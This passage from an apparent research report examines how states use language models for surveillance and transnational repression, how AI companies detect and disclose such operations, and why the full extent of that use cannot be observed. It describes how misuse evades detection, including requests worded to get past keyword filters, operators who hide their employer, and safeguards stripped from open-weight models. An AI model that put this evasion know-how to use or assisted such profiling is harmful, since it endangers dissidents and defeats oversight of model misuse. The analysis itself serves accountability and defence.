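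The evidence for the first three comes from the cases described above and has the same gaps. The fourth is mostly a warning about what could follow, and the researchers acknowledge that Anthropic's report does not show that online reconnaissance led to physical attacks. They still value the report's operational detail, because earlier warnings had mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do.

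In earlier interviews with people affected by digital transnational repression, the researchers found that threats caused fear and isolation and led some people to censor themselves or give up advocacy. This makes harm harder to measure, because surveillance can do harm even when the model's precision is low. A dissident who believes that a model can unmask anyone may stop writing, even if the model would have named the wrong person.

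*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* recommends that AI companies track transnational repression separately from domestic surveillance and influence operations. It bases its recommendations on UN principles on business and human rights, under which a company must deal with harms it is involved in. It reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly responded by 8 November 2026.

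The researchers' first group of recommendations is about disclosure. They think other developers probably encounter similar operations, but there are no standardised reports to compare. For example, OpenAI's disclosures describe individual requests in detail but can't be compared with Anthropic's to find out which company's model gave more help. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the anoni.net summary, suggests comparing future reports by whether they report transnational repression separately, what action the company took, whom it notified and which records it kept.

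Those comparisons would help hold companies to account but would not measure uplift. A company could also report how many people a user tried to identify, how many names the model proposed, how many requests it refused and how long each dossier took. The company could take most of these figures from its own logs without publishing anything about the targets.

The researchers also want companies to warn the communities that an operation targets. Google and Apple already notify users when they detect state-backed attacks on them, but an AI company has a harder task because the person in the dossier may never have used its product, and the company may have no safe way to reach them. The researchers therefore propose general warnings in languages and formats that each community can understand. Such a warning can't tell any one person whether they are in a file, but it avoids having the company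 look up and contact each dissident, which could itself expose them.

To detect misuse, the researchers advise companies to look for combinations of activities, because requests can easily get past a filter for obviously repressive words, whether or not the user is trying to avoid it. They would flag a customer who monitors a community, locates its members, infers their politics and profiles their vulnerabilities. Profiling vulnerabilities makes the combination more suspicious, because a market researcher or pollster may do the first three but has little reason to record who has a relative in prison.

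Finally, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* recommends that companies preserve detailed records of each incident, including the evidence of who was responsible. Digital repression that ended in physical harm has already led to civil lawsuits and criminal investigations, and a court might use a company's logs to establish what an agency knew about a victim and when. The researchers acknowledge that the law on what to keep varies by country and remains disputed.

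## What cannot be observed about use by states

Anthropic banned the Malian consultant's account, but the ban didn't disable the finished surveillance platform, because it runs local models on the state's own computers. If the consultant had also used a downloaded model for the engineering, no AI company would have had any record of the work.

### Models that developers can't monitor

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see who uses it or for what. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second congressional committee spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents, received classified briefings and consulted federal agencies, but still found much of the use hard to track. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

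The committees have a reason to dwell on the risks of Chinese models because they want to promote American alternatives, but downloads are equally hard to trace whichever country a model comes from. Researchers who can't demand documents have even less chance than the committees of finding out what a foreign security ministry has downloaded.

A ministry that downloads a model can also remove its refusals. The committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Open-weight models can also be good at identifying people, and two were among the five best configurations in AgentDoxx. Evaluators can download and test the same models, but they can't learn from the tests how many ministries use them, on what data or with how many staff.

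Governments may also use a commercial model with its developer's agreement, on a classified network or inside a contractor's product. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites reports that Maven, a US military system from the contractor Palantir, had incorporated a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports, but adds that the extent of such use remains unclear. Investigators who find out more may not be able to publish it. The congressional report, for example, has a classified annex.

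### The missing denominator

The number of operations a company detects depends on how many there are and what share it catches. If a company detects ten operations, there are 20 in all if it catches half of them, and 200 if it catches one in twenty. Nothing the companies have published establishes what share they catch.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. If a company reports ten operations one year and twenty the next, government use may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

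The known cases can also give a false picture of what states use models for, because some uses are easier to spot than others. Here is an invented example:

| Use | Operations | Share detected | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly asking for profiles of critics | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Routine coding for a surveillance system | 200 | 2% | 4 |

Coding was ten times as common as profiling, but a reader of the company's report would think that profiling was two and a half times as common as coding.

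Careless users are probably overrepresented among detected cases as well. In the operation that compiled dossiers on religious leaders, one user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. An officer who never mentions an employer and whose requests look like a recruitment agency's may go undetected.

Two companies could estimate the total number of operations by comparing the ones they detected, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose one company detects 20 operations, another detects 15, and three appear on both lists. The first company detected three of the second company's 15, or 20%. If it detected the same share of all operations, there were about 20 / 0.2 = 100.

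This method assumes that the two companies find operations independently, but they often don't. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya, apparently without government involvement, after a tip from OpenAI. If tips from the first company in the example led the second to three more of the same operations, the lists would have 20 and 18 entries with six in common, and the estimate would fall to 60. The companies would therefore need to record which cases began with a tip. Operations that are easy for one company to spot are probably also easy for the other, which makes the estimate too low as well. The estimate would also leave out states that use only local models.

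They would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that fed the same central system. This activity could count as 16 operations, two, or one.

### Who was behind an account, and what happened next

A company that detects an operation may not know who ran it. Anthropic has high confidence that the Iranian units were associated with security agencies, but only medium confidence that a contractor for government clients produced the automated news briefings. It has low confidence that the operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor rather than a state security body. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that "likely originated in China". Their users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

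These doubts affect estimates of uplift as well as judgments about blame, because a state security bureau can demand phone records that a contractor may not be able to get.

Harm is even harder to observe, because it may come months after the model is used. Suppose a model links a pseudonymous account to a teacher in March, and the provider closes the agency's account in April. An officer checks the phone company's records in June and summons the teacher for questioning in September. The provider, which saw the request, does not see the interrogation. The teacher's lawyer may get the phone records without the model's output.

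In one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian-linked user built software to analyse a private Telegram group, including the connections among its 244 members. Anthropic doesn't report who the members were or what happened to them. It also notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but it doesn't connect any of those cases to the Malian platform.

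### What a state could already do

A language model that helps identify people in a laboratory test may not help as much in a state that can find them by other means. Police who seize one activist's phone may get the phone number of everyone in a group chat, and an informer in the group can supply the names.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that China's control also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. A neighbour who knows which family is angry about a demolished home may be more useful than any analysis of posts. Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to matter more in countries without such a network, because a government can now buy parts of a surveillance system that it could never have built itself.

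State powers can also make a model more useful. A seized phone might hold 80,000 messages, which would take an officer about 111 hours to read at five seconds each. A police force that seizes a hundred phones after a protest may leave most of them unread. If a model can summarise them all in a day, the model and the power to seize phones each make the other more useful. An experiment that gives analysts only public posts would not measure this gain.

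The laboratory result could therefore be too high or too low for a particular agency, and outsiders can't tell which. Security services don't publish how many anonymous critics each officer identified before language models arrived. Anthropic reports that one of the Iranian organisations claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year, but there is no figure for an earlier year to compare it with.

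### Was labour the bottleneck?

Political scientists disagree about how much states gain from such systems. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that the gain is smaller than people fear, because flagging more people leads officials to punish harmless ones and provoke a backlash, while flagging fewer means missing real opponents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering won't remove this dilemma, partly because credible threats are rare. Citizens also adapt by using coded language or moving from public posts to private chats. The local officials who supply the figures have reason to distort them, because superiors judge these officials on whether they prevent unrest.

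China's "zero-COVID" policy is the main example showing that overreach can force a government to retreat. Local officials enforced strict controls for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The example is weaker evidence about identifying critics, because the protesters objected to lockdowns that confined whole neighbourhoods, whereas a system that names the wrong 500 people may never cause a protest.

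The argument also applies better to prediction than to identification. No one can be certain, even with perfect records, whether someone will organise a protest next month, but a post already has an author, and an officer can often check whether the right person has been identified. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that digital surveillance can identify opponents and discourage people from speaking, at least in the short run.

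Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a state represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they write, because people who fear punishment stop revealing what they think. A general-purpose language model partly avoids this problem because its developer can train it on text from freer countries, but it still can't find an opinion that the writer has left out.

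Other critics doubt that the state can act on what it learns. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because rulers still depend on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Officials may even reject a system because it works. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese anti-corruption system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who had much more power to get a system withdrawn than dissidents do.

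The opposing view is that states already had the data and the will to use it, and lacked only the staff to read it all. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls the US National Security Agency's mass data collection, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could show Congress little more than the discovery of a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. It had collected far more data than it could analyse. Ball argues that language models have removed that limit, so the amount of surveillance in a country now depends only on its policies and budget.

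Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, apply the same reasoning to a Chinese law that took effect in the summer of 2026. The law covers what parents teach their children and, as written, what people say abroad. They argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law that broad. This shows why the state would want such a system, but it is not evidence that the state has a working one.

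Ball's example doesn't prove that analysis was the bottleneck either. People who fund terrorism are rare, so the agency might have found few of them even with unlimited staff. Critics of a government are usually much more common, so a state that became able to read everything could find many more of them.

If a model saves labour in reading the data, questioning suspects may become the bottleneck. Suppose a bureau's officers can question 100 people a week, and the model increases the weekly list of suspects from 80 to 800. The number questioned rises only from 80 to 100, but the bureau can choose the 100 it most wants to question and watch the other 700 without sending anyone to their homes.

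Much of the sceptical evidence is about whether surveillance gives a regime the control it wants. Carrozza and colleagues cite a monitoring project's finding that public dissent in China kept rising as digital surveillance grew, though they acknowledge that it might have risen faster without the surveillance. A regime can fail to stop protests and still jail twice as many critics as before. For evaluators measuring uplift in identification, how many people are identified matters more than whether the regime is secure, and neither side has data on how many are identified.

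### Democratic governments

Because of courts and newspapers, outsiders can learn more about government contracts in democracies than in most autocracies, but they can't necessarily learn how agencies use the models. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out over the limits in a $200 million contract. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass spying on Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

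In February the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may still drop Claude and choose another supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

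The dispute made public what each side wanted in the contract. The ruling was about retaliation, so it isn't evidence of whether any agency had used a language model to watch Americans. It also doesn't help anyone check whether officials keep to a limit they have agreed to. If a model runs on a classified network, even the developer may be unable to see officials' prompts.

The two sets of terms differ most where mass surveillance is legal. Federal agencies can lawfully buy bulk data, and Ball describes how they could use it against protesters. Someone who logs in to a delivery service with a social media account, even once, may tie that account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Ball's scenario is hypothetical, but it relies on existing technology.

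In that scenario, the purchased data make the link and a language model adds little. The model would help more with sorting, by finding which of a million accounts were organising a protest. Evaluators would therefore need to know what data an agency had bought to estimate the model's uplift.

### Substitutes for direct observation

**Procurement records** show who bought what, when and for how much. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 Chinese government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found purchases in the largest cities and the smallest villages, but the systems were only partly coordinated and their results were uncertain. A notice may describe what an official hoped for or a vendor promised, and the equipment may never have worked. If a police bureau downloads a free model, the only procurement record might be an order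 for ordinary servers. Tenders would be most useful for measuring uplift if they stated how many analysts a system would replace.

**Leaked documents** can describe a system's actual functions and workload. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on a brochure from the surveillance vendor S2T, found in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic later saw a user it linked to S2T using Claude to build features that closely matched those in the brochure. The match is valuable evidence because the two sources are independent. But the brochure is marketing material, and Anthropic could not confirm the later stages the brochure described, which included infiltrating private groups and hacking devices.

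Internal reports can mislead in the same direction, because officials judged on results have reason to inflate them. The Iranian organisation's 6,388 profiles might include people it had just copied from an old list. Leaks may also become rarer. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats can use AI to root out officials who leak.

**Interviews with exiles** are among the few ways to learn what happened after an identification. A former detainee may remember that the interrogator quoted a pseudonymous post, or asked about a post that someone else had written. Reports of misattributed posts would help show how often a state names the wrong person. But the detainee seldom knows where the name came from, and the interrogator may credit a computer to protect an informer. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "panopticon bluff" for exaggerating what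 AI can detect. Interviewers also can't reach people who are still in prison, and they may miss people the state never found. For a rough baseline, they could ask the same questions of people whom police questioned before language models were widely available.

Court files may contain dates and exhibits that help show how police identified a suspect. If police obtained the suspect's phone records before linking the suspect to a pseudonymous account, the records probably led to the identification. If they began by requesting one particular person's records, they already had a name from another source, which may not appear in the file. Police can start with a model's suggestion, confirm it with a phone record and show the court only the record. Court files also leave out everyone whom police warned, followed or forced out of a job without bringing charges, and many governments try political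 cases in secret.

Required reporting by developers would cover the requests made to their models, which the other sources rarely do. A regulator could require every developer to count surveillance cases in the same way and to disclose how each investigation began. Counts alone would discourage searching, because a company that searched hard and found 40 operations would look worse than one that barely searched and found four. Developers should therefore also report how much activity they reviewed and what share of planted test operations they caught. A reporting rule wouldn't cover models that a ministry runs itself, and it might exempt classified contracts, so a fall in reported cases could mean only that agencies had switched to these.

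These sources are more useful in combination. Suppose procurement notices show that some provincial bureaus installed a system in 2026 and others didn't. Interviews and court files might then show how many people each group had questioned over anonymous posts:

| | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaus that installed the system | 40 | 90 |
| Bureaus that did not | 40 | 60 |

In this invented example, questioning rose by 50 in the first group and by 20 in the second, so the system might account for the extra 30. But the first group may have bought the system because protests were already growing there, or may have hired more officers that year. Bureaus in the second group might also have been running a downloaded model that appears in no procurement notice, and the comparison would then understate what models added.
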